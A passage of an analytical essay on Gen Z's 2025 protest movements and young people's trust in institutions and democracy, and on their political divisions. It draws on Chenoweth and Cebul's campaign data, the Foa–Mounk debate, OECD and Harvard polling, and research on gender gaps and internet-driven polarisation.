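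Corruption was the most widely shared complaint, but protesters were angry about problems in their own countries, such as politicians in Indonesia and hospitals in Morocco. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, describe a grievance that resonated worldwide and symbols that spread easily between countries. Neither they nor the Council on Foreign Relations describes a joint organisation or a binding decision that movements in several countries made together.

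Protesters can copy one another without agreeing on anything. A student in Madagascar could borrow the pirate flag without asking anyone in Nepal or requiring them to give anything up. International cooperation is difficult because countries want different things, and these movements never had to settle a conflict of interest between countries. They might have to one day, since corrupt officials often hide money abroad. A joint campaign to recover stolen money would require the movements to agree on targets, share evidence and decide who should get the proceeds. That would be a much better test of the fourth premise than a common flag.

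The outcome of the protests depended heavily on each country's government and army. Indonesians protested against a monthly housing allowance for members of parliament that was many times the minimum wage. The government withdrew a pay rise for lawmakers and stayed in power. Moroccan security forces arrested thousands of protesters, some of whom received harsh prison sentences. In Madagascar, the protests began over water and electricity cuts and ended in a military coup against President Andry Rajoelina.

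Bangladesh's uprising came a year earlier. The protests grew after the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August. Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate then in his eighties, led an interim government, and students founded their own party. By late 2025 the country was preparing for an election, and the interim government had barred Hasina's party from taking part. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations reports that young people in Bangladesh, as in Nepal and Madagascar, felt shut out of the transition they had brought about.

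### Youth participation in 199 campaigns

These cases are few, and journalists pay more attention to uprisings that topple a leader. Chenoweth and Cebul's broader table covers 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, grouped by how many of the front-line participants were young. All the campaigns were "maximalist", meaning they tried to remove a national leader or win independence.

| Youth participation in the front line | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
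|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Limited | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Moderate | 63 | 20 | 32% |
| Extensive | 100 | 56 | 56% |

Campaigns with extensive youth participation succeeded most often. If participation made no difference, success rates this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But campaigns with moderate participation did worse than those with limited participation, so the figures don't show that success rises steadily with youth participation.

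Chenoweth and Cebul cite a separate estimate that the average campaign is more than twice as likely to succeed with extensive youth participation as with limited participation. They define extensive as young people making up more than half of the front line, and limited as less than a tenth. In the table, however, the success rate with extensive participation (56%) is only 1.4 times the rate with limited participation (40%). With just 30 campaigns in the limited group, chance could account for that difference.

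The essay's main text does not explain how the other study reached its figure. The reference to an "average" campaign suggests a statistical model that compares campaigns facing similar conditions, and such a model can easily produce a larger ratio than the raw table. Suppose that most youth-heavy campaigns faced strong governments and most others faced weak ones, with these invented success rates:

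| Opponent | Extensive youth participation | Limited youth participation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak government | 88% (a fifth of campaigns) | 44% (four-fifths of campaigns) |
| Strong government | 48% (four-fifths of campaigns) | 24% (a fifth of campaigns) |
| All campaigns | 56% | 40% |

Against either kind of government, the youth-heavy campaigns succeed twice as often. The totals don't show this because those campaigns usually faced the harder kind of government. The real data may have a similar problem, since Chenoweth and Cebul report that campaigns with many young people tend to meet harsher repression, even though they are no more violent. Readers can also confuse probability with odds. The odds of success were 56 to 44 with extensive participation and 12 to 18 with limited participation. That makes the odds 1.9 times as high with extensive participation, but the probability only 1.4 times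 as high.

Even a well-adjusted ratio would not prove that young people caused the successes. They may join campaigns that already look likely to win, or a collapsing economy may both weaken a government and leave young people with time to protest. Large campaigns may also attract more students and succeed because of their size. A model can adjust for such factors only if researchers have measured them. Chenoweth and Cebul still offer reasons youth participation might help, including young people's commitment, inventive tactics and ability to build coalitions across social divisions.

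The data are even weaker evidence about digital natives. They end in 2020, when the oldest of Gen Z were 23, so most of the young people in these campaigns belonged to earlier generations. Many of the campaigns took place before smartphones existed. The strong association between youth and protest over those three decades looks like an effect of age rather than generation.

Success in the table also means only that a campaign achieved its stated aim. Chenoweth and Cebul report that youth participation is associated with more democracy in the years after a campaign, but one study they cite found no association with lower youth unemployment.

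### The dispute over leaderless movements

Most of the recent movements avoided formal leaders. Their members exchanged messages as equals, and anyone could propose a slogan or a meeting place. This makes a movement quick to start and hard to stop, because the police cannot end it by arresting a few people. Governments also find it harder to buy off a movement without leaders. The podcast Democracy in Question? explains that Serbia's students deliberately stayed leaderless after the government had won over the leaders of earlier protests. However, being leaderless does not fully protect a movement. Hong Kong's 2019 movement had no central command, and the authorities still suppressed many of its main organisers.

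In Nepal, the movement's lack of central leadership made its march hard to coordinate and control. Beforehand, some organisers told people to bring sunblock and water, while anonymous users asked how to make petrol bombs. Different posts gave different starting times. A youth leader promised that there would be no arson, but nobody had the authority to enforce this. Waging Nonviolence (2025) notes that experts' explanations for the declining success of nonviolent movements include violence on the edges of protests and too much reliance on digital organising.

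Bargaining is also difficult. Governments that offer concessions usually want the protesters to go home in return, and a movement has less to offer if nobody can promise this. Chenoweth and Cebul add that negotiated transitions often produce the most durable democracies, so groups with clear representatives have more influence on what follows. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes several experts who think leaderless movements struggle to turn demands into laws. One of them, Joshua Kurlantzick, argues that young activists could gain influence by working with parties and civic groups, as Thai protesters did after 2020.

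The best evidence for the other side came from Serbia in October 2026. Students there began protesting after part of a renovated railway station collapsed in November 2024, killing 16 people, and continued for two years. They then ran their own list of candidates against President Aleksandar Vučić's party. Vučić conceded defeat on 25 October, according to Daily Sabah's *Serbian student-led movement ousts Vucic in major election upset* (2026). Euronews' *Political earthquake in Serbia* (2026) called the result the collapse of a political order that had lasted since 2012.

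The students' victory shows that a leaderless movement can win national power, but it leaves open whether such a movement can govern. *After More Than A Decade Of Vucic, What Comes Next For Serbia?* (Cvetkovic and Bogdanovic, 2026) reports analysts' warnings that the winners have "no leader and no sharp policy focus". A movement can agree that a president must go without agreeing on taxes or relations with Russia, but it has to face those disagreements once it takes office.

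"Leaderless" may also be the wrong word for the protests that worked. Serbia's students had no single leader, but they kept up a campaign long enough to fight an election, which takes organisation. Nepal's protesters got a candidate into office only after Hami Nepal had taken charge of the server, the shortlist and the contacts with the army. In both countries people did the work of leaders, though the Serbian students seem to have shared it more widely.

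### How new the form is

Young people overthrew governments long before Discord. Nieman Reports' *Nepal's Discord Revolution and the Press* points out that mass protests brought down Nepal's rulers in 1990 and 2006. Mulmi observes that every generation of Nepalis has overthrown a government without achieving lasting change. In Serbia, the student movement Otpor helped to remove Slobodan Milošević in 2000, four years before Facebook existed.

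Online organising also predates 2025. Social media helped to spread the Arab Spring in 2011, when today's youngest Nepali protesters were infants or not yet born. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters used Apple's AirDrop to pass leaflets between nearby iPhones. Nepalis did much the same in 2025 with Bitchat, an app that sends messages from phone to phone without the internet. It gained more than 48,000 downloads in a few days. The Elcano Royal Institute compares these movements with the protests in India after a gang rape in Delhi in 2012. Social media brought huge crowds onto the streets, but attention faded after days or weeks, and lasting change depended more on institutional reforms and organised groups.

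Some evidence suggests that generations used the platforms differently. Nieman Reports found hardly anyone over 35 in Nepal's Discord discussions, and one source recalled Oli asking what Discord was. But Basyal credited the pandemic, when people learned to hold conversations online during lockdowns. If he is right, the young protesters owed part of their skill to a period effect, and older people could have learned it too.

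The vote was the newest element. Mulmi thinks Karki may be the first prime minister in history chosen in an online poll, and no earlier movement appears to have nominated a head of government this way. Online polls have not yet become a regular way to choose leaders, even in Nepal. By 24 September the server had grown to 160,000 members, but activity on it had slowed, and Nepalis chose their next prime minister through an ordinary parliamentary election.

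## Younger people's trust in institutions and democracy

Nepal's young protesters overthrew a government they distrusted, then relied on a president, an army and an ordinary election to replace it. The fifth premise of the strong claim is that young people trust shared institutions enough for cooperation to last. In the United States, young adults' trust in government has fallen to its lowest level in more than 25 years of polling. Across the richer democracies as a whole, people under 30 trust their governments only slightly less than people over 50 do, and the gap has shrunk since 2021. Political scientists disagree about whether young people are also becoming less attached to democracy itself.

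### Why large-scale cooperation depends on trust

Suppose fishing crews from a dozen countries agree on a quota. In these invented figures, a crew that keeps to the quota earns 10 if the others do the same, because fish stocks recover, but only 2 if they don't. A crew that ignores the quota earns 6 either way. If a crew thinks the others will comply with probability p, it can expect to earn

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

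by complying. That is more than 6 only if p is above one half. Two fleets with identical boats and interests could therefore behave in opposite ways, simply because one expects the rules to hold and the other doesn't.

Crews that trust each other may still cheat if cheating earns them more. Suppose a crew that cheats while everyone else complies earns 12. Each crew then does better by cheating, even if it is certain the others are honest, unless fines cost a cheat more than 2 on average. So the crews need an inspector they trust to catch cheats from every country and refuse bribes. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, which can carry out reforms with less enforcement when people trust them.

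People can trust some parts of a political system and not others. A young woman might trust her neighbours and the courts, think the cabinet is corrupt, and still want to choose its successor by election. In 1975 the political scientist David Easton distinguished support for a particular government from support for the system under which it governs. Much of the argument about young people and democracy is about which of these attitudes surveys measure.

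### The dispute over attachment to democracy

Trust in parliaments and courts fell for decades in North America and Western Europe. Many political scientists thought this fairly harmless because they believed younger, better-informed citizens had become harder to please but still valued democracy. Foa and Mounk (2016) argued in *The Democratic Disconnect* that young people were turning away from democracy as a system. They used data from the World Values Survey, which repeats the same questions in many countries every few years. In one question, respondents rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a democracy. Of Americans born before the Second World War, 72% answered 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980.

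Several prominent scholars challenged this analysis, and the *Journal of Democracy*, which had published the essay, put their critiques online. One objection was that Foa and Mounk counted only answers of 10, which treated a 9 the same as a 1. A note to the original essay gives results for other cut-off points. The middle row of the table below is 100 minus the other two rows.

| Importance of living in a democracy | Americans born in 1930s | Americans born since 1980 | Europeans born in 1930s | Europeans born since 1980 |
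|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 85% | 43% | 68% | 59% |
| 6 to 8 | 11% | 36% | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 5 | 4% | 21% | 6% | 11% |

The American gap is 42 points whether or not answers of 9 are included. But the critics were right that the headline figure makes young people look more hostile than they were. Most of the young Americans who did not answer 9 or 10 chose a number from 6 to 8, and only about a fifth of the cohort answered in the lower half of the scale. Foa and Mounk's description of the millennial generation as "much more indifferent" fits that fifth better than the 70% who did not answer 10.

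The choice of countries matters more. In Europe the gap at 9 or 10 was 9 points, less than a quarter of the American gap. Norris (2018), in *Online Exchange on “Democratic Deconsolidation”*, objected that the pattern was clearest in English-speaking democracies and did not hold throughout the West. Foa and Mounk (2018), who defended their thesis in the same exchange, had by then reported a similar pattern in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Sweden, but three of the five are English-speaking. Their original essay also noted that young people in China, India and sub-Saharan Africa tended to have a more liberal idea of democracy than older people there. So even if Foa and Mounk were right about the West, they had not shown that young people worldwide reject democracy.

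Critics also suspected an age effect. The surveys behind the 72% and 30% figures took place between 2005 and 2014, when everyone born since 1980 was still fairly young. Foa and Mounk had anticipated this with a comparison over time. In 1995, 16% of Americans in their late teens and early twenties called democracy a bad way to run the country. In 2011, 24% of Americans that age did. Among those who had been young in 1995, the share rose from 16% to 20% over the same period.

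These figures are inconclusive because they cannot separate the effects of age, period and cohort. The 8-point rise between the two groups of young people combines the effects of events and later birth, while the 4-point rise among those who were young in 1995 combines the effects of events and ageing. If ageing makes no difference, events account for 4 of the 8 points and later birth for the other 4. But if ageing 16 years makes people 4 points less hostile to democracy, events account for all 8 points. Chance may also have contributed, since the two American samples contained only 1,452 and 2,164 people of all ages.

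Foa and Mounk concluded that the young were giving up on protest as well as parties, because only one in fifteen American millennials had joined a demonstration in the previous year, compared with one in eleven baby boomers. It is unclear whether that is still true. In a Harvard poll in spring 2026, 13% of Americans under 30 said they had attended a political rally or demonstration, but the question was not limited to the previous year.

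### Satisfaction with democracy at the same age

Foa later led a much larger study at Cambridge, *Youth and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Foa, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). It combined 43 survey series from 1973 to 2020, covering 4.8 million people in 160 countries. All the surveys asked people how satisfied they were with the way democracy worked in their own country. For 75 countries, the researchers could compare generations at the same age. They kept the list of countries constant, so that countries dropping out could not create a trend, and weighted each country by population.

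In a 2020 study published by the Bennett School, a policy institute at Cambridge, each generation was less satisfied with democracy than the one before it had been at the same age. By their mid-thirties, 55% of millennials were dissatisfied. Millennials had also grown less satisfied as they got older, which contradicts the common belief that young people become less critical with age.

The first millennials to reach their late teens, around the turn of the century, were more satisfied with democracy than their parents' generation. Their satisfaction began to fall after the recession of the early 2000s and dropped sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. If Mannheim was right that a generation's outlook forms at about 17, the oldest millennials should have stayed satisfied. Their later disappointment looks more like a reaction to what happened to them as adults.

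The worldwide average also hides large differences between countries. Satisfaction rose from one generation to the next in about as many countries as it fell in, but the average declined because the falls were concentrated in large countries such as the United States, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, and because the sample left out India, which had too few early surveys. In eastern Europe each generation was more satisfied than the last. In Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as a group, the generations were equally satisfied at the same age.

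Foa and colleagues attribute much of the discontent to economic exclusion. In the five countries hit hardest by the eurozone crisis, most young people were satisfied with democracy when youth unemployment was close to the national rate, but became dissatisfied when it rose to 25 percentage points above that rate. Gaps in satisfaction between young and old also tended to be wider in countries with more unequal wealth. These are correlations, but they fit the timing of the millennials' disappointment.

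The study found that satisfaction with democracy among people aged 18 to 34 rose by an average of 16 points during the first term of a populist leader, meaning one who claims to speak for the real people against a corrupt elite. Satisfaction rose under populists of the left and the right, with Donald Trump's first presidency as the main exception. When a moderate defeated a populist challenger, young people's satisfaction did not change.

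Some of that rise may be a natural recovery. Youth satisfaction had been falling for about five years before the recent populist victories, and a measure at an unusually low point often rises again. The comparison with moderate winners makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, although populists may have won where discontent was deepest. Better economic performance doesn't explain the rise. In Greece, young people's satisfaction kept rising under the left-wing party Syriza even after its 2015 referendum helped push the country back into recession.

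A rise in satisfaction is not necessarily good for institutions. Foa and colleagues acknowledge that the question mainly measures how well people think the system is working, and someone may be satisfied with a leader who ignores the courts. They also found that populists who stayed in office for more than two terms tended to bring on a serious crisis of confidence in democracy. The data end in 2020, so the younger people in the study are mostly millennials.

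### Trust in national governments since 2021

The best recent comparison by age comes from a survey of 33 OECD countries, excluding the United States. In most of them, polling companies surveyed volunteers online between September and November 2025, selecting them to match the population by characteristics such as age. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) gives the percentage of people who rated their trust in the national government at 6 or more out of 10.

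| Age | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 38 | 44 | 34 |
| 30–49 | 37 | 42 | 32 |
| 50 and over | 43 | 45 | 41 |

The oldest group was 5 points more trusting than the youngest, and nearly all of that difference was among women. Young men trusted their governments about as much as older men did. People in their thirties and forties, who include most millennials, were no more trusting than people under 30.

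The age gap has been closing. In the 18 countries with comparable data from all three rounds of the survey, young people's trust rose while older people's fell slightly.

| Year | 18–29 | 50 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 47 | 10 |
| 2023 | 39 | 43 | 4 |
| 2025 | 42 | 44 | 2 |

New arrivals probably don't explain the youngest group's 5-point rise in trust. About a third of the group's birth years change in four years, so the newcomers would have to be roughly 15 points more trusting than the people who left. More likely, many young people changed their minds, and much of what made them less trusting than their elders in 2021 was temporary.

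Young people trusted the government more than older people did in Australia, Chile, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and in the OECD candidate countries Bulgaria and Peru. In Australia, 60% of people under 30 trusted the government, compared with 45% of those aged 50 and over. The age gap partly depends on who is in power. Australia and the United Kingdom had centre-left governments at the time, which younger voters there tend to prefer. Across the OECD, people who had backed a governing party were 26 percentage points more likely than others to trust the government. A change of government could therefore reverse the age gap in some countries without changing anyone's view of democracy.

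UN DESA, the United Nations department that studies economic and social policy, looked at a longer period and compared people born in different decades when they were the same age. It found that complete distrust of government had risen from each ten-year cohort to the next. Nearly a quarter of people born in the 1990s said they did not trust their government at all when surveyed between the ages of 25 and 34. This is compatible with the OECD's results, because today's young adults may be less trusting than young adults were decades ago, while older people have also lost trust and the gap between them has narrowed.

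Trust in government varies much less with age than with whether people think they have a say in what the government does. The OECD found that 69% of people who believed they had a say trusted the government, compared with 22% of those who believed they didn't. Some of that 47-point gap may arise because people who already trust a government are more willing to believe that it listens. Worry about household finances was associated with an 18-point difference in trust, more than three times the difference associated with age.

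In the OECD countries, adults who trust other people are also more likely to trust institutions. Among those who generally trusted others, 54% trusted their national government and 75% the police, compared with 14% and 38% of those who didn't. Tang contrasted older people's vertical trust in ministers with Generation Alpha's horizontal trust in one another. If the two kinds of trust are also linked among Tang's young collaborators, learning to trust one another online might strengthen their trust in institutions. But a generation that lost all confidence in institutions would probably find it harder to trust strangers too.

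### Record distrust among young Americans

Young Americans are far less trusting than these averages suggest. The Harvard Youth Poll, run by Harvard University's Institute of Politics (IOP), has surveyed them since 2000. Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) asked 2,018 people aged 18 to 29, in late March and early April, how often they trusted each institution to do the right thing.

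| Institution | All or most of the time (%) | Some of the time (%) | Never (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 39 | 34 | 22 |
| Supreme Court | 28 | 43 | 24 |
| President | 19 | 31 | 45 |
| Congress | 16 | 52 | 27 |
| Federal government | 15 | 50 | 30 |

According to *New poll* (Selker, 2026), the 15% for the federal government was the lowest in the poll's history. Half the respondents chose "some of the time", a reasonable answer about any large organisation, so the other 85% did not all lack trust. The OECD asked for a rating out of 10, so its percentages are not directly comparable.

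Young Americans' mood had not improved by autumn, when only 9% thought the country was heading in the right direction (Peck and Talev, 2026, *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*). The figure comes from a new round of the poll, with 2,024 respondents from a randomly recruited panel. The poll's director, John Della Volpe, told Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, that this share equalled a low from spring 2024, under a different president. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that only 34% trusted the November elections to be fair and accurate, while 40% had little or no trust in them.

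Harvard surveys nobody over 29, so its figures cannot show that this distrust is limited to young people. Zimmerman (2026) writes in *Many U.S. Young Adults Do Not Trust Political Institutions* that trust in the federal government is at its lowest point in American history, which suggests that older people have lost much of their trust as well.

Young Americans remain more attached to democracy than to the institutions that run it. In Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), 64% said American democracy was in trouble or had already failed, but 72% said it was important that the country remain a democracy, down from 78% in 2021. That share fell 7 points among Republicans but only 1 point among both Democrats and independents, too little to explain the 6-point drop overall. Part of the decline therefore probably came from growth in the share of independents, who value democracy less than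 supporters of either party do.

### Whether distrust prevents reform or motivates it

On a pessimistic reading, people who distrust today's institutions will also distrust new ones. A new body for sharing fish stocks or regulating AI would need members who accept decisions that go against them, and distrustful people are more likely to see those decisions as fraudulent. Survey answers from young Americans give this reading some support. Only 33% said they would definitely vote in November 2026, down from 40% before the 2018 and 2022 elections. In spring, 25% described themselves as cynical about the whole political system, while 12% felt motivated and ready to take part. Only 8% had taken part in a political, government or issue-related organisation in the previous year.

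Some young people may also reject the habits that any shared institution depends on. Foa and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 48% of young Europeans did not consider democracy the best form of government, though most of them thought it neither better nor worse than the alternatives. In a 2019 survey, younger people in Western democracies were also more likely than older people to believe that you can tell whether someone is good or bad from their politics. People who believe this may struggle to accept a government run by the other side.

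A more hopeful reading is that young people distrust institutions because the institutions have served them badly, and that this distrust gives them a reason to build better ones. Zimmerman suggests that corruption, cuts to services such as food assistance, and overreach by immigration officers may explain young Americans' distrust. Della Volpe sees the same concern about corruption and concentrated power in the youth movements of Nepal, Bangladesh and Europe. Young people also seem to notice when governments do well. Foa and colleagues found high satisfaction in Iceland, Germany and Taiwan, where young people could find work and affordable housing more easily.

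People can also distrust an institution and still support the rules that protect it. In Harvard's spring 2026 poll, only 28% of young Americans trusted the Supreme Court all or most of the time, but 62% said a president who had declared an extreme emergency should not defy court orders, and only 13% found defying them acceptable. Only 16% trusted Congress, but 53% said a president should not bypass it. About a fifth were unsure in each case. Many respondents seem to want the courts and Congress to work properly rather than to be rid of them.

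If distrust is mainly a response to bad performance, trust should return when performance improves. The OECD's figures offer some support for this. Young people's trust rose by 5 points in four years, and in countries where trust changed noticeably, it tended to follow people's views of whether government was reliable and responsive on complex issues. On the pessimistic reading, trust will stay low even after corruption falls and jobs return. The populist victories complicate both predictions, because young people's satisfaction rose even where the economy got worse. Feeling heard may matter to them as much as material results, and a leader can make people feel heard without improving those results.

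Researchers could test more directly whether distrust motivates people to build new institutions. They could measure trust in existing institutions among a random sample of young adults, then invite them to a new citizens' assembly. If the distrustful attended as often as others and accepted decisions they had opposed, their distrust would not be a major obstacle to new institutions. If they stayed away or refused to accept such decisions, the pessimists would have the better case. Protest is weaker evidence because people can unite to remove a corrupt government without being willing to obey its replacement.

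For now, the hopeful reading explains more of the changes in trust, but the pessimistic one better describes how many distrustful young Americans behave. Even a justified loss of trust can make cooperation harder. For example, a crew with good reason to think the inspector takes bribes will still ignore the quota.

### Whether distrustful people turn to AI

Young voters may support AI government because they have given up on politicians, according to Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute. The wish to bypass politicians predates chatbots. Foa and Mounk reported that the share of Americans who approved of experts, rather than the government, making decisions rose from 36% in 1995 to 49% in 2011. People who want neutral experts in charge might see AI as the most neutral expert available.

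Young Americans as a group have not transferred their trust in this way. In Harvard's autumn 2025 poll, 52% trusted AI for school and work tasks, but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 23% for advice about their personal lives. Most respondents still trusted human experts on vaccines, with 79% trusting their own doctor and 76% trusting scientists and researchers. Their distrust was directed mainly at politicians, parties and the mainstream media, so those who distrusted Congress could still turn to human experts rather than a chatbot.

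Many young people also seem to regard AI as another powerful interest. In Harvard's autumn 2026 poll, 64% said AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, and 68% said the same about the power of large corporations. In the Melbourne study, people who trusted AI also tended to trust the companies behind it and the laws that govern it, so losing faith in companies and regulators may make people trust AI less.

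Averages for a whole generation could hide a distrustful minority that prefers AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust government and AI, including with particular public decisions. Even people who preferred AI to politicians would have to trust the government or company that chose the system, set its goals and carried out its decisions.

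## Political divisions among the young and support for international cooperation

The fifth premise of the strong claim also requires young people to agree enough to act together. In most European countries, the political gap between young women and young men is either absent or decades old, although news stories since 2024 have described a generation splitting into left-wing women and right-wing men. In the United States, political polarisation grew most among older people, who used the internet least. Young adults in many countries think better of the United Nations than older people do, but their views on how dangerous AI is depend heavily on where they live.

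### Disagreement and dislike

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of political opponents, and it can rise or fall separately from disagreement over policy. Two flatmates may want the same policies but refuse to speak because one votes for a party the other dislikes, while others argue about immigration every evening and still get along. Mannheim thought one generation could contain rival units, so disagreement alone would not refute the strong claim. People who want different things can still bargain, but if they despise each other they may reject a deal that suits them both because of who proposed it.

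American researchers often measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, combined the ratings into one figure:

polarisation = (Democrats' rating of Democrats − their rating of Republicans) + (Republicans' rating of Republicans − their rating of Democrats)

If both sides give their own party an average rating of 70 and the other party 25, the figure is 45 + 45 = 90. It falls to 80 if everyone becomes 5 points warmer toward the other party, but also if everyone becomes 5 points cooler toward their own, even though nobody then likes the other side any better.

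### Young women and young men in Europe

In early 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that young women in several developed countries were moving left while young men moved right. Nennstiel and Hudde's *A growing gender divide among young adults in ideological left–right self-placement?* is the largest test of that claim in Europe. It uses surveys from 1990 to 2023 in which more than 466,000 people aged 20 to 29, in 32 countries, placed themselves on a scale from left to right. The table combines its results with Stats and Society's breakdown of the last group, from *Boys are not turning rightward, and girls are not going woke*.

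| Pattern among people aged 20–29 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Men and women in almost the same place | 14 |
| Women further left, by a roughly stable amount | 7 |
| Gap widening as men move right and women move left | 6 |
| Gap widening mainly because women move left faster | 5 |

The popular story therefore fits six of the 32 countries, including France and Sweden. Even where the gap had grown, it was mostly small to moderate. Population Europe's *Not so polarised* also reports that young men in most countries had stayed where they were or moved slightly left. The gap is not new. Dassonneville (2021), in *Change and continuity in the ideological gender gap*, found that women in rich countries have placed themselves to the left of men since about the mid-1990s.

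Alexander, Avramovska and colleagues (2026), in *EqualiZe*, found a clearer divide when they analysed a different survey for foundations that want to help progressive parties. Across Europe as a whole, the gap between men and women in 2024 was widest among people aged 15 to 29. Men of all ages placed themselves about equally far to the right, while young women were further left than older women. The two results are compatible, since a widening gap in 11 countries can raise the average gap for Europe even if nothing changes in the other 21.

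Results for single countries are less reliable. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, one of the foundations behind *EqualiZe*, lists Germany as the only one of five closely studied countries where young men and women did not differ on the left-right scale, but *Youth and the new gender divide*, by Improta and Mannoni, lists it among the countries where the gap is particularly wide. Improta and Mannoni's survey covered people aged 18 to 34, many of whom were too old for *EqualiZe*. A national sample may also include only one or two hundred young men and as many young women, so chance alone can shift the gap noticeably.

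German election results suggest that the left-right scale does not fully capture political divisions among the young. Women aged 18 to 24 were especially likely to vote for the Greens in 2021 and for the Left Party in 2025, while men of that age leaned toward the far right and the liberals. By 2025 the gender gap in far-right voting was largest among the youngest voters. Alexander and colleagues note that younger Western Europeans link "left" and "right" more closely to immigration and the environment than older people do. Two people can therefore both call themselves moderate while one is thinking about taxes and the other about immigration.

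Just over 21% of young men across Europe supported far-right parties in 2024, compared with about 14% of young women, according to the political scientist Đorđe Milosav in EESC Info's *Are young European men more likely to vote far right*. Nearly four in five young men supported other parties. A survey after the 2024 European elections found that young men were no more likely than middle-aged men to have voted for the far right, but were more likely than any other group to say they might do so one day.

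Attitudes to gender equality divide young men and women more consistently than votes do. In Norway, about 24% of boys aged 15 to 18 agreed that equality had gone too far, compared with about 3% of girls. Among people aged 19 to 29, the figures were 14% and 2%. The boys may keep this view for life, or drop it as they meet women at work and university. Which sex looks unusual also depends on the wording of the question. Young men stood out in one European survey for agreeing that women's advances threatened men's opportunities, while young women stood out in a later one for disagreeing that discrimination against women was over.

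Competition for jobs may explain part of this divide. In a South Korean experiment that Alexander and colleagues describe, researchers prompted some men to think of women as rivals in the labour market. Men under 40 then became more likely to believe that gender quotas in politics would lower men's status, while older men did not. If scarce jobs make young men see equality as a loss, a better job market might narrow the divide even if the disagreement over feminism remains.

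Milosav also tested whether a male influencer could bridge the divide. He showed participants the same Instagram post but varied the influencer's politics. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants were more willing to like or share the post when the influencer shared their politics. The post had no detectable effect on misogynistic attitudes. Participants were apparently reacting to the influencer's politics rather than the post's content, which is closer to affective polarisation than to a dispute over policy.

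### How young Americans voted in 2026

CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, reports in *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* (2026) that 56% of young American men backed Donald Trump for president in 2024, but 65% voted for a Democrat in the 2026 congressional elections. Deckman's *The Gen Z Midterm Vote and What It Means* (2026) cites a Pew study that checks whether people really voted and puts Trump's 2024 share of young men's votes lower, at 46%. The swing toward the Democrats was at least 21 points on the first figure and at least 11 on the second, so the usual account of young men's turn to the right in 2024 depends partly on which poll one believes.

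Over two years, only two of the twelve birth years in the 18-to-29 age group change. Many young men must therefore have changed their minds, or those who did not vote in 2026 were disproportionately Trump supporters. Both may be true, because fewer people vote in midterm elections. A fixed generational outlook would not shift this far in two years.

Young women still voted more Democratic than young men, by 12 points. The Survey Center on American Life's *A Growing Gender Divide Among Young Voters* (2022) reported a difference of 18 points in 2022, and YMRP's *Young Men Go Blue* reported 24 points in Virginia's 2025 election for governor. These figures come from different polls and kinds of election, so they don't establish a trend. But CIRCLE's data allow comparison of the gender gap with other divisions among voters aged 18 to 29 in the same election.

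| Young voters compared | Voted Democratic (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LGBT / not LGBT | 92 / 65 | 27 |
| Black / white | 90 / 63 | 27 |
| Urban / rural | 80 / 59 | 21 |
| Women / men | 77 / 65 | 12 |
| Bachelor's degree / high-school diploma | 74 / 71 | 3 |

Most voters in each of these groups chose the Democrat, but much of their agreement was about opposing Trump. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of about 80,000 people, found that young voters were more likely than older ones to say they were voting to oppose him. Voters who unite against a president can still disagree about what should follow him. Voters also don't necessarily represent young people as a whole. CIRCLE points to polls of young people in general, including nonvoters, that find them about evenly split between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

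### Whether the internet polarised the young

Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation rose more among older Americans than among the young, the opposite of what we would expect if growing up online made people hostile to their opponents. They combined nine measures from a long-running American election survey into an index and compared its growth between 1996 and 2012 in different age groups. The measures included the party ratings described above, voting for one party in every contest, and the match between people's party and their views. In 2012 about 80% of people aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with fewer than 20% of those aged 75 and over.

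| Age group | Rise in polarisation index, 1996–2012 |
|---|---|
| All adults | 0.18 |
| 18–39 | 0.05 |
| 75 and over | 0.38 |

Eight of the nine measures of political polarization rose more among the oldest group than the youngest. The later journal version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), used eight measures, with people over 65 as the oldest group, and reached the same conclusion. By then the data ran to 2016, according to Brown University (2017), where Shapiro worked.

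This is good evidence that the internet was not the main cause of the national trend. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that it could still be the main cause if young people polarised online influenced their elders, or pushed politicians and television channels to extremes that older people then followed. But young people watch the same politicians, so the internet would have affected them both directly and indirectly. Older people would therefore have to be far more susceptible to the indirect effects, or something else would have to have made the young less polarised. The researchers' summary for the Cato Institute concludes that such indirect effects would need to be quite large.

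The study shows less about digital natives than people often assume. It measured how fast polarisation grew in each age group, and a group that was already highly polarised can show slow growth. The people in each age band also changed over time. Those aged 18 to 39 in 2012 were born from about 1973 to 1994, so most belonged to Tapscott's Net Generation and none to Gen Z. Even in 2016, the oldest members of Gen Z were 19. The index also combines dislike of opponents with consistency of opinion, which are different things.

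Later research on individuals is less favourable to the internet. According to *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, most studies that could test for causes found that internet and social media use increased polarisation in established democracies. Exceptions included a two-month Facebook experiment in which reading news from the other side reduced affective polarisation. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports that using Twitter was associated with a tiny rise in affective polarisation, of 0.03 standard deviations.

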